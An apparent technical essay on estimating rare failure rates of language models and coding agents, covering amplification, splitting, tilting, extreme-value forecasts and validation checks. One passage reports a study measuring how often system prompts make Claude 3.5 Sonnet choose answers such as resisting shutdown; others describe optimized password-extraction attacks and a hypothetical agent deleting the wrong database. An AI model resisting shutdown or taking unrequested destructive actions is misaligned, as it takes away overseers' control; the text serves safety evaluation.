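Reichherzer and colleagues' own method, ALE (amplify, locate, estimate), requires judged outputs at only one strength. Their running example is a version of Qwen3-8B they trained to compare two secret codes securely. The model fails if it writes a plain equality test, because the test's running time can reveal information about the secret. A simple program recognizes this failure, so the judge is unlikely to be the weak point.

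ALE amplifies the failure by combining the next-token probabilities of the model before and after the security training, with an adjustable strength. A strength of −1 gives the trained model and 0 gives the original. Strengths above 0 continue in the same direction, past the original, and make the failure more common. One unit of strength is the difference made by that particular training, so a slope measured for one model cannot be reused for another. Engineers, by contrast, can often apply a known activation energy to a new component with the same failure mechanism.

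The next step is to find a strength at which failures are common but the failure rate has not begun to flatten towards 100%. Trial and error would require judging many outputs, so ALE instead measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far the amplified model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. This calculation needs only the token probabilities. The divergence rises as failures become more common and levels off once nearly every output is a failure. ALE uses this shape to roughly estimate where the logarithm of the failure rate is rising steadily, then picks the highest strength in that range. Most scans used 128 unjudged rollouts at each of 13 to 23 strengths. In the running example, the scan gave a strength of 4.5.

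The divergence shows where to measure, but the last step is still needed to find the failure rate. The level at which the divergence flattens depends on both the original model's failure rate and how amplification changes the mix of failing outputs, and the scan cannot separate the two effects.

For the estimate, Reichherzer and colleagues ran the model 1,024 times at strength 4.5 and counted 124 failures, a rate of 12.1%. Drawing a line through this point also requires a slope, which would normally require failure rates at other strengths. ALE instead calculates the slope from the probabilities of the failing outputs. Each failing output has a score, the proportional rate at which its probability grows as the strength increases. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so its proportional growth rate is the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities.

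Suppose there are only two failing outputs. One has a probability of 10% and a score of 2, and the other has a probability of 2% and a score of 0.5. The failure rate is 12%, and it is growing by 0.10 × 2 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.21 per unit of strength. Dividing by 0.12 gives a slope of 1.75. In a random batch of failures, about five in six will be of the first kind, so a plain average of their scores also comes to about 1.75. ALE averages the scores of the 124 failures in the same way, and then estimates the failure rate at any lower strength *β* as:

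(124/1,024) × exp[−slope × (4.5 − *β*)]

With a slope of 1.7, chosen here for illustration, the original model would fail about once in 17,000 rollouts and the trained one about once in 95,000. Because the trained model is 5.5 units away from the measurement, a 10% error in the slope makes its estimate wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

The estimate will also be wrong if the line bends. Reichherzer and colleagues show that this error grows with the square of the distance. If the slope changed by 0.1 per unit over that distance, the estimate for the trained model would be off by a factor of about 4.5. The batch shows how sharply the line bends at 4.5 but doesn't limit how it bends between there and −1, so a certifier would have to justify such a limit in some other way.

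As a cross-check, ALE reweights the same 124 failures by how likely the deployed model was to produce them. Reweighting requires the amplified model to produce the deployed model's failures often enough for them to appear in the batch, but it does not require a straight line. Because the two estimates depend on different assumptions, a large gap between them means at least one assumption is probably wrong.

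Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 targets, each a particular version of Qwen3-8B on a particular coding prompt. Every target had at least five directly observed failures. ALE's extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of them, down to rates of a few in 100,000, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. On the targets that both methods covered, ALE's typical error was a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.1 for a line through four strengths with the same total number of judged rollouts.

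ALE saves more on judging than on running the model. For the 29 targets that asked for a single line of code, Reichherzer and colleagues judged 14,300 rollouts but had to run 50,200 because of the scans. The saving is valuable if people or expensive tests do the judging, but it matters less if a simple program does.

### When the amplified model fails in other ways

The other 12 targets asked for complete functions, which can fail in several ways. Reichherzer and colleagues checked what share of each target's directly observed failures also appeared, as the same program, among the amplified model's failures. These five targets show how much this overlap matters:

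| Directly measured failure rate | Failures also found under amplification | Extrapolated rate ÷ measured rate | Reweighted rate ÷ measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in 100,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 10 in 100,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8 in 100,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 390 in 100,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 19 in 100,000 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

For the first target, reweighting gave a failure rate about one hundredth of the measured rate, because the amplified model had failed in different ways from the deployed model. The 95% interval was only 0.8% to 2% of the measured rate, so the estimate looked precise. Choosing the strength with a separate judged sample, roughly as Angell and colleagues do, gave almost the same wrong estimate. For the second target, one rare failure happened to appear in the batch, and its very large weight made the estimate 11 times too high. When the overlap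 was nearly complete, reweighting was accurate and extrapolation tended to overestimate the failure rate. But a tester cannot calculate the overlap in advance, because that requires failures from the deployed model.

The second and third targets come from the same task, which is to write a function that converts a YAML file (a common format for settings) to another format. Training had taught the model to load the file with a safe command instead of one that can run hidden code. In all 13 failures that Reichherzer and colleagues counted directly for these two targets, the code used the safe command and did nothing unsafe, but it failed the benchmark's security test because it didn't handle an error that the command can raise.

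Amplification weakens the preference for the safe command, so it probably produced mostly failures of the other kind. The slope therefore came mainly from a different type of failure than the rate it was supposed to predict, which makes it hard to credit the method for the close agreement on the second target. For the third target, which is the same model after one more training step, the extrapolated rate was about eight times too low.

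Too much amplification also causes errors. On a task where 698 of the 1,024 amplified outputs failed, extrapolation would have overestimated the failure rates of two versions of the model by factors of 11 and 71. ALE now gives no estimate when more than half of the batch fails, and the 41 targets do not include this task. Reichherzer and colleagues added the rule after they had measured this task's failure rates directly, so it still needs testing on new tasks.

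Reweighting can go wrong at high strengths even when most of its estimates look good. When Reichherzer and colleagues sampled three units above the strength that ALE had chosen, the typical error was still only a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. A single output had supplied 99% of the corresponding estimate at two units above, and it no longer appeared in the batch at three. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same danger. Its automated search for an altered model can concentrate on a few easily found failures, which makes the estimates highly variable.

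### Sampling without altering the model

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample every token from the deployed model rather than an altered one. They use a form of splitting: while the model is writing, the tester repeatedly moves effort towards unfinished answers that look likely to become failures.

Suppose the tester has a model begin 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and pauses it after a few tokens. Ten answers look risky and 990 look harmless. The tester replaces the ten with 500 copies, which share their total weight of 1/100, so each copy has a weight of 1/50,000. The tester also keeps 500 of the harmless answers, which share the remaining 99/100. The model then continues all 1,000 answers, choosing new tokens at random, so the copies soon diverge. If five of the risky copies end in failure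 and nothing else does, the estimated failure rate is 5/50,000, or one in 10,000.

Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the tester groups the answers. A poor grouping makes individual estimates vary more but does not change their long-run average. In the example, a failure among the answers that looked harmless would add about 1/500 to the estimate, 20 times the total from the five risky copies. A run that happens to miss such failures will still produce too low an estimate, as with importance sampling.

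Whether the method is more efficient than direct sampling therefore depends on the grouping. Liu and colleagues tested it on a small model that writes children's stories, using a prompt whose continuation was toxic about 1.24 times in 100,000. Grouping unfinished stories by their toxicity so far was less efficient than direct sampling, because the ending is hard to predict from the first few words. The best grouping used the model's internal activations at first and the toxicity score later, and was about 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling.

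Liu and colleagues report that the average of 40 runs with this grouping was within about 4% of the reference rate, compared with about 35% for the method of Angell and colleagues. Both figures are uncertain, partly because the reference rate comes from only about 13 toxic stories in a million and so has a standard error of about 28%. Single runs also varied so much that chance could explain the difference between the two methods. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation of a single run was larger than the failure rate.

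The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold on another prompt, which raised the failure rate from about 4 to 29 in 100,000, and recalculated every estimate from the existing samples. The two methods that steer the model towards failures now gave rates about 60% too low, because they had concentrated on stories that met the old definition. The weighted ensemble estimates were off by at most about 14%. Without the weighted ensemble, a certifier who tightens the definition after reading borderline cases would have to repeat the test.

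*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the model unchanged but samples whole answers in a biased way. The method starts with a finished answer, cuts it at a random point, and has the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, favouring versions that score higher on whatever the tester is measuring. Over many steps, this produces answers from a "tilted" distribution, in which extreme values are common. The tester repeats the process at several strengths of bias and combines the results with weights that remove the bias.

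They also tested it on another small story-writing model, asking how often it produces text that is very hard to read. With the same number of generated tokens, about 400 million, their method reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. One of the most extreme stories described a friend named "Trurururu" and repeated "ru" dozens of times. It scored as difficult text because the readability formula counts letters per word, and the nonsense word was very long. Reading the amplified failures therefore also shows whether the definition of failure measures what the tester intended.

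It is hard to know when the process has run long enough. Each new version resembles the previous one, so the method can keep producing similar answers for a long time and miss others. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of steps, some estimates for the rarest results changed by almost as much as their final value. They think these estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude. The method also needs a measure that rises gradually towards failure, such as readability, and many safety failures lack one.

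In return, the method needs very little access. An outside evaluator could use it on a commercial model without seeing the model's weights or token probabilities, as long as the service lets them supply the beginning of an answer for the model to continue.

### Allowing for error in a claim

Suppose the developer of the coding agent amplifies its failures and estimates that the deployed version fails in 5 of every million tasks, half the permitted rate of one in 100,000. ALE's worst underestimate on complete functions was about eight times too low. An error of that size here would put the true rate at 40 in a million, four times the limit. To allow for such an error, the estimate would have to be below about 1.2 in a million, which is lower than any rate at which Reichherzer and colleagues have checked the method.

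A factor of three would not be a safe allowance either. Reichherzer and colleagues' estimates were within a factor of three for 90% of their targets. That would fall short of 95% confidence even if the targets were a random sample of possible failures, which they were not. Most of the programs were also short, while an agent's task may involve hundreds of tool calls. Angell and colleagues explain how to multiply the weights over several turns, but they have not tested this, and longer outputs make the weights more uneven.

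For now, the developer could use amplification to compare two versions of the agent, or to find kinds of failure that deserve a direct test. The developer would have to run the amplified agent in isolated copies of the real systems, since it would cause serious damage often. The methods differ in what they require and how far anyone has checked them:

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | Lowest rate checked by direct sampling | Known error |
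|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | The altered model produces all the important kinds of failure | About 1 in 10,000 | In tests of a similar method on code, up to about 60 times too low |
| Logit path extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | Token probabilities of the model and a less safe variant | The logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line | About 1 in 100,000, for ranking prompts | Misses failures that the variant does not share |
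| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities before and after training | The slope stays the same down to the deployed model | A few in 100,000 | More than a factor of three for 4 of 41 targets |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Unfinished answers and, for the best results, internal activations | The grouping separates risky answers from harmless ones early | About 1 in 100,000 | Single runs vary by more than the rate itself |
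| Tilting (Dorman and colleagues) | Answers only, with control over how they begin | The measure rises gradually and the process runs long enough | About 1 in a million, for readability | Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the rarest estimates by almost as much as their final value |

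## Forecasting deployment failures from near-misses in a small test

Amplification produces failures and then corrects the estimate to account for them. A developer can also make a forecast from a test with no failures if each input receives a risk score, as in splitting. A thousand passes look the same whether the system nearly failed ten times or never came close, but risk scores distinguish the two cases. How quickly the scores rise among the few riskiest inputs suggests how much higher they might go in a larger sample.

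These forecasts use extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The theory's central result is that, for a wide range of distributions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, each fixed increase in the score makes higher scores rarer by about the same factor, so a plot of the logarithm of rarity against the score is roughly a straight line. The second pattern describes scores with an upper limit, and the third describes scores with heavy tails, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than in the Gumbel pattern.

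Traffic engineers apply the same idea to near-misses, which they call traffic conflicts, because crashes at any one junction are too rare to count. One measure of a conflict is the time between one car leaving a spot and another car reaching it. A gap of zero is a crash. Suppose that in a week of video, 1,000 pairs of cars come within 2 seconds of each other, 100 within 1.5 seconds and 10 within 1 second. Each time the threshold drops by half a second, conflicts become ten times rarer. If that pattern holds down to zero, there will be about one gap under half a second per week and one crash every ten weeks, although the video contains no crash.

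This forecast assumes that crashes are extreme outcomes of the same process that produces near-misses. Like splitting, it can miss failures that give no warning, such as a crash in which one driver never notices the other car.

### From 1,000 queries to a million

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, adapted this approach to language models. Unlike Angell and colleagues' forecast, theirs can predict risks higher than any in the test. The method has five steps:

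1. Draw test queries from the same distribution as the deployment queries, and estimate for each one the probability *p* that the model's answer is a failure.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out both very small probabilities and those close to 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores and assign each a rarity. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest has a rarity of about one in 1,000 and the tenth about one in 100.
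4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of rarity against the score.
5. Extend the line to the rarity of the worst query in deployment, such as one in a million, and convert the score there back to a probability.

With this choice of score, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the logarithm of the highest *p* by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is 2:

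| Share of queries at least this risky | Chance of failure per answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

A test that took one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would have had only about a one in 9,000 chance of showing a failure. But the line implies that the worst of a million queries will fail about a third of the time. Adding up the probabilities along the line gives about six expected failures if each of the million queries receives one answer. A certificate would state this failure rate of about six in a million, but the worst query's failure probability matters more if someone can find that query and repeat it.

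The straight line is partly a guess. Jones and colleagues reason by analogy with how a language model's errors shrink as training continues, since searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimization. Like the inverse power law for insulation, the pattern has to be justified by how well it fits data.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each query, they calculated how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions were to answer with a particular sentence containing harmful information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

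Across all the test and deployment sizes tried, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the actual value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had a larger average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

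The line had a larger advantage in forecasting how many queries would exceed a given risk, such as a 50% chance of producing a harmful keyword. Its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with more than 3 for the bell curve. The chance of at least one failure anywhere in deployment is closest to what a certificate requires. For forecasts of that chance from tests of 1,000 queries, the line's error was 1.3 orders of magnitude and the bell curve's was 2.5.

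Calculating the probability of one exact sentence takes little compute but misses every other wording of the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and searched each one for a keyword. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When the highest risk was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

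They also tested whether any of 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose answers such as resisting a shutdown. The forecasts of the highest risk were even more accurate here, but each question had only two answer choices, which leaves less room for large errors.

All these experiments drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, and no deployment was more than about 1,000 times as large as its test. The example above, from 1,000 queries to a million, is at the edge of that range. Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasting for billions of queries requires only slightly more extrapolation on the logarithmic plot. The extra distance on the plot is small, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

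### Why the line can miss

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces part of the forecast error to chance in which inputs the test includes. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but its true rarity varies from test to test and, on a log scale, is on average more extreme than that. The fitted scores therefore rise too quickly with rarity, and the forecast tends to be too high. If the tail were exactly straight, a forecast made from 1,000 queries for a deployment of a million would on average be right for a deployment of nearly ten million.

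*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, apparently an earlier version of the same paper, described this over-prediction as erring on the side of safety. The later version warns against relying on it as a safety margin, because its size depends on the number of top scores used, how far the forecast extrapolates and the shape of the tail. Assigning rarities differently can remove the bias, but not the random error around it. In a forecast from 44 inputs to 891 using ten scores, the typical error on a perfectly straight tail is equivalent to misjudging the size of the deployment by a factor of about 25. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that no comparable method using the same ten scores could reduce the mean squared error by more than about half.

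A straight-line forecast is too high if scores rise more and more slowly as inputs get rarer, for example because they are approaching a ceiling, and too low if scores rise faster and faster.

The most dangerous error comes from a rare kind of input that is missing from the test. Suppose one query in 10,000 in the invented example is of a type that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, in which case its top ten scores will lie on the same line as before. The developer will forecast six failures in a million queries, but the roughly 100 queries of this type will add about 50 more. The developer could not detect the mistake from the scores, and a better method of fitting the line would not help.

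A general check that test queries resemble real ones cannot rule this out either. Schwarzer and Niekum show that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. A developer who can bound the difference in the tail itself can adjust the forecast. If inputs at each high risk level will be at most five times as common after release as in the test, forecasting for a deployment five times as large offsets the shift in inputs, but not the other errors.

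### Forecasts on real users' prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real messages to ChatGPT marked as toxic in WildChat, a public dataset. The risk score was the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, using 44 prompts to forecast the worst result in a larger set.

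For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Both ends of that range came from Gemma models, and neither model family became steadily easier or harder to forecast with increasing model size.

The queries in Jones and colleagues' misuse experiments came from a single instruction per topic, which may explain why their forecasts were less often too low. Real prompts are more varied, so a small test is more likely to miss a kind of prompt that matters. But forecasts can also be too high. In a related analysis of Qwen3-0.6B, with deployments ten times as large as the test, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A developer therefore cannot measure the error at one test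 size and apply the same correction at another.

### Training a model to fail predictably

If no forecasting method can detect a kind of failure that the test lacks, another option is to change the model. Schwarzer and Niekum repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small mock test and a large mock deployment, measured the error in forecasting the mock deployment from the mock test, and trained the model to reduce that error.

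A model can become predictable by failing more often, so training for predictability needs a safeguard. In an early trial without one, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of the failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method applies only adjustments that would lower an input's risk score.

They tested it in two invented settings. In one, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, has to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts are attacks that a search program optimized against it. In the other, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts are full of traps. The mock tests usually contained none of these rare, dangerous cases, but the mock deployments usually contained at least one.

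| | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in squared forecast error | About 60 times | 14 times |
| The same, from training only to lower risk or raise performance | Less than 6 times | 15 times |
| The same, from correcting the original model's forecasts | Less than 6 times | 6 times |

The reduction in the password game is equivalent to cutting the typical error from a factor of about 57 to a factor of 1.8. On the grid, the method did no better than ordinary training until Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected each forecast for its average bias. This correction raised the reductions to 52-fold for their method and 26-fold for ordinary training.

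The gain in forecast accuracy in the password game matters less than it seems, because the training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as ordinary training did. The model will practically never leak the password on such prompts, whether or not the forecast is accurate. Predictability would be more valuable for a risk that training cannot remove. Results from a gentler version of the method are closer to that case, because it changed the model far less. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts.

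The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. A first run at that size reduced the squared error by a factor of only 1.44, partly because the model leaked the password so readily that its failures were not rare. After they strengthened the instructions and regenerated the attacks, the average reduction factor was at least 131 at each of the four sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, though individual runs ranged from 6 to 3,820.

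A more basic objection is that training against a risk score can make the score unreliable. The password score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could lower it by leaking the password a few words later instead. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them after the first token, while the trained model leaked it in none.

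Their first runs on the toxic prompts also failed, because the models stopped giving usable answers and most of their replies consisted of asterisks. In these runs, the probability of an offensive first word fell by 47 to 83 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts improved at every model size. The check meant to limit changes to the model measured a different token, so it did not detect the collapse. Ordinary training with the same faulty check had the same result, and Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for their method.

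A developer who uses this training therefore needs a measure of failure that was not used in it. The training also requires scores for deployment-sized sets of inputs that include the rare, dangerous kind. A developer with such a set could often measure the risk directly, so the method is most useful for someone who must make many later forecasts from small tests. It gives no assurance about kinds of input missing from both the training set and the test.

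### Choosing the score

The best score for a certificate is the probability of the failure as the claim defines it, because adding up these probabilities across inputs gives the expected number of failures. A substitute, such as the probability of one harmful sentence or a bad first word, is acceptable only if the developer can show that it rises and falls with the probability of the real failure. One check is to score inputs from past incidents, which should rank near the top if the substitute is sound.

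The score also has to vary among the riskiest inputs. If the developer estimates *p* from 100 answers per query, every query with a risk far below 1% will probably score zero, and the developer can't fit a line to scores that are all zero. Jones and colleagues raised the number of answers to 500 when fewer than ten queries had produced any failure. Amplification could estimate such small probabilities with fewer answers, and the developer can stop sampling early from queries that clearly won't reach the top ten.

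The coding agent is a harder case, because running each long task hundreds of times is expensive. The developer could instead grade each task by the severity of the worst action the user did not request, with grade 7 counting as a failure. Suppose that in 50,000 tasks, 500 reach grade 4, 50 reach grade 5, five reach grade 6 and none reaches grade 7. Each grade is reached a tenth as often as the one below it, so extrapolating gives an expected 0.5 failures in 50,000 tasks. That equals the permitted rate of one in 100,000.

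That forecast could easily be wrong. A count of five tasks at severity 6 is consistent with an expected count anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7, and the severity grades may not be evenly spaced. The forecast also assumes that serious failures are worse versions of mild ones, but an agent that confuses two databases may delete the wrong one without making smaller mistakes first.

### Choosing the number of top scores and reporting the uncertainty

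Fitting the line to more scores reduces the random error but requires the tail to be straight over a longer range. Jones and colleagues used ten scores. Schwarzer and Niekum used 50 out of 250 for their gentler training on toxic prompts, because with fewer scores the error is large even if the tail is straight. But when they forecast one measure of how improbable ChatGPT's replies were under Qwen3-0.6B, raising the number of scores from 10 to 500 made the average error about six times larger.

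A developer should choose how many near-misses to fit the line to before seeing the results, then repeat the forecast with other numbers, such as 10, 20 and 50. If the forecasts differ by more than chance would explain, the tail is probably curved or mixes different types of failure, and the developer should not rely on the line.

Jones and colleagues' method gives a single figure with no confidence interval, and they list uncertainty estimates as future work. For an exactly straight tail, the standard formula for an exponential distribution supplies one. Applied to the example of 1,000 queries, it gives these bounds on the number of failures in a million:

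| Method | Best estimate | 95% upper bound | Assumption about the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the top 10 scores | 6 | About 100 | Straight beyond the riskiest 1% of queries |
| Line through the top 50 scores | 6 | About 28 | Straight beyond the riskiest 5% of queries |
| Direct testing with no failures | 0 | 3,000 | None |

Even the weaker forecast lowers the upper bound by a factor of 30, a large gain from a test of this size. But the bound is already 17 times the best estimate, even though it allows only for chance. If the developer had used the top 50 scores, the bound would not cover the 50 extra failures from a missing type of query.

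The developer can check how often the line fails by testing it on existing data. With 50,000 scored tasks, the developer could draw 500 at random, forecast the highest score among the rest, and repeat this several hundred times. If the forecast is more than ten times too low in 5% of trials, a tenfold margin would have covered the other 95%. But the trials all reuse the same tasks and extrapolate only about a hundredfold, so they cannot justify the same margin for a deployment of 50 million tasks.

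A report of the forecast should therefore give the score, the number of top scores, the ratio of deployment size to test size, the upper bound and the results of any rehearsal. It should also give the direct bound, since that is all the test supports for kinds of input it did not contain. In the example, any particular kind missing from the 1,000 test queries probably makes up less than 0.3% of use, but that could still be nearly 3,000 queries in a million.

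## Checking whether an accelerated result holds, including for unknown failures

The confidence interval of an accelerated test covers only sampling error. A mistake in the link between the test and normal use can also make the estimate wrong by orders of magnitude. A developer can look for such a mistake with four checks, starting with the one that depends on the fewest assumptions.

### Four checks on the link

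The first check is to test the method on failure rates that brute-force sampling can confirm. The developer picks failures of the same kind as the target but more common, perhaps from an earlier version of the system, and estimates their rates before anyone counts them directly. At one failure in 10,000, a million direct trials give about 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. With only five failures, the true rate could be anywhere from a third of the measured rate to 2.3 times it, so the check is inconclusive if the accelerated estimate differs from the measured rate by a factor of two.

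The check fails if the estimates differ from the direct counts by more than chance would explain, or if they tend to be too high or too low. On complete functions, one reweighting method that Reichherzer and colleagues tested had almost the same typical error as ALE, a factor of about 1.4. But its estimates averaged about half the true rates, while ALE's averaged 1.2 times the true rates. Underestimates are worse for a certificate. A developer who finds such a bias should look for its cause. Doubling every later estimate would be safe only if the bias stayed the same at much lower rates. It may not, since the forecasts from near-misses ran too low at some test sizes and too high at others.

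A few successes are weak evidence that a method is reliable. To be 95% confident that it stays within its margin for at least 95% of similar targets, the developer needs about 59 successes in a row. Success at a failure rate of one in 10,000 also doesn't show that the method is accurate at one in 10 million. For example, if the method fits a straight line to a trend that curves, an error of a factor of 1.4 will grow to a factor of about 3.8 when the method extrapolates twice as far.

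The developer should next repeat the test at several strengths and estimate the normal failure rate separately from each. If three strengths give 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 failures in 10 million, the method has passed. If they give 4, 2 and 1 as the strength rises, the estimate is halving at each step, and a weaker test would probably give 8 or more. The developer should then test at weaker strengths, which need more trials, until the estimates level off, and cannot certify any of them if they never do.

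Failing this check does not prove that the estimate is wrong. In ALE's running example, a straight line through four strengths missed the measured rates at two higher strengths, yet its estimates were within a factor of about 2.5 of both direct counts. Reichherzer and colleagues attribute part of that agreement to luck.

The third check compares two estimators that rely on different assumptions, such as ALE's extrapolation and its reweighting. If they disagree by more than chance explains, the developer should not average them, because the average would still include the wrong one. It is better to find out which failures account for most of the weight, and to enlarge the batch or change the strength. Until someone explains the gap, it is better to use the higher estimate, or none.

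Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimators can share a source of error. In one case, ALE's extrapolation was about eight times too low. Its reweighted estimate and an estimate from a third method, which used its own batch, were even lower. The 95% intervals of all three overlapped, so a tester without the direct count would have concluded that they roughly agreed. All three relied on amplified failures that mostly differed from the natural ones.

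The last check compares the failures themselves. The developer collects natural failures from incidents and direct tests, sorts them by cause under a rule fixed in advance, and looks for each cause among the accelerated failures. If a cause does not appear there, the acceleration misses at least one failure mode, and that mode's acceleration factor is 1 until the developer finds a way to speed it up. If the test uses planted faults, the developer must also check whether the safeguards miss natural faults as often as planted ones.

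If 20 randomly chosen natural failures all have a match among the accelerated failures, the developer can be 95% confident that unmatched causes make up less than 14% of the failure rate. With 59 matches, that limit falls to 5%, which would nearly settle the question of unknown modes. But if the system fails twice in 10 million uses, collecting 59 natural failures takes about 300 million uses, so the comparison is most convincing for failures common enough that they hardly need acceleration.

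### Failure modes that the acceleration does not reach

Suppose a system has passed all four checks. Accelerated tests put the total rate of its known failure modes at no more than 2 × 10⁻⁷ per use, or one failure in 5 million uses. The developer has also run a million natural trials without a failure. By the 3/*p* rule, those trials limit the rate of failures that the acceleration does not reach to about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per use. The certified total is the sum of the two limits, about 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is 16 times the figure from the accelerated tests.

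Acceleration lowers the bound only for the modes it speeds up. For the others, the developer has only the natural trials, and once the known modes are well below 3 × 10⁻⁶, further acceleration hardly changes the total:

| Natural trials without a failure | Bound on unreached modes | Total with known modes at 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Total with known modes at 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.02 × 10⁻⁶ |
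| 10 million | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 million | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

A million trials without any failure already bound the total failure rate at 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the accelerated tests do not lower the bound here. They help when a known failure occurs in the natural trials, which has an 18% chance of happening if the known modes occur at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷. Direct testing alone would then give a bound of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, but a developer who listed the known modes before the trials can set that failure aside and still claim 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. If each bound is set at 97.5% confidence so that their sum holds at 95%, the bound from the natural trials rises to 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ and the total to about 3.9 × 10⁻⁶.

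Restricting the system may be the easiest way to shrink the unreached part. For the coding agent that receives dangerous credentials in only 2% of its tasks, a million failure-free tasks with those credentials would limit unreached failures to 6 × 10⁻⁸ of all tasks. The accelerated tests would then determine most of the total.

### The chance that the next failure is of a new type

Natural trials often produce a failure that nobody had listed. The developer adds it to the list and then has to estimate how likely another unlisted failure is. The standard statistical method is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed with I. J. Good while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War (Böhme, *STADS*, 2018).

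The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If a naturalist has recorded 200 animals, and six species appear only once in the notes, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about 6/200, or 3%. The reasoning is that if one animal is removed at random from the notes, its species will be missing from the rest only if it was recorded just once, which is true for six of the 200 animals.

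Böhme applied the idea to fuzzing, which feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. A "species" is a piece of code that a run reaches, and a bug that no run has triggered counts as an undiscovered species. The chance that the next input reveals a bug, called the residual risk, therefore cannot exceed the chance that it reveals a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that when a fuzzing campaign has exposed no error, the Good-Turing estimate serves as an upper bound on the residual risk. If 20 pieces of code were each reached in only one of a million runs, the estimate is 20 in a million.

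Dividing the number of pieces of code seen exactly once by the number of runs tends to overestimate the chance that the next run reaches new code, because one unusual run can reach many new pieces at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which the hundredth run is the first to enter a long, rarely used branch. The number of pieces seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain a piece seen only once, which gives three runs and an estimate of 0.03. On eight real programs, this version had a median error one-fifth as large, and testers who used it to decide when to stop would waste about a seventh as much time.

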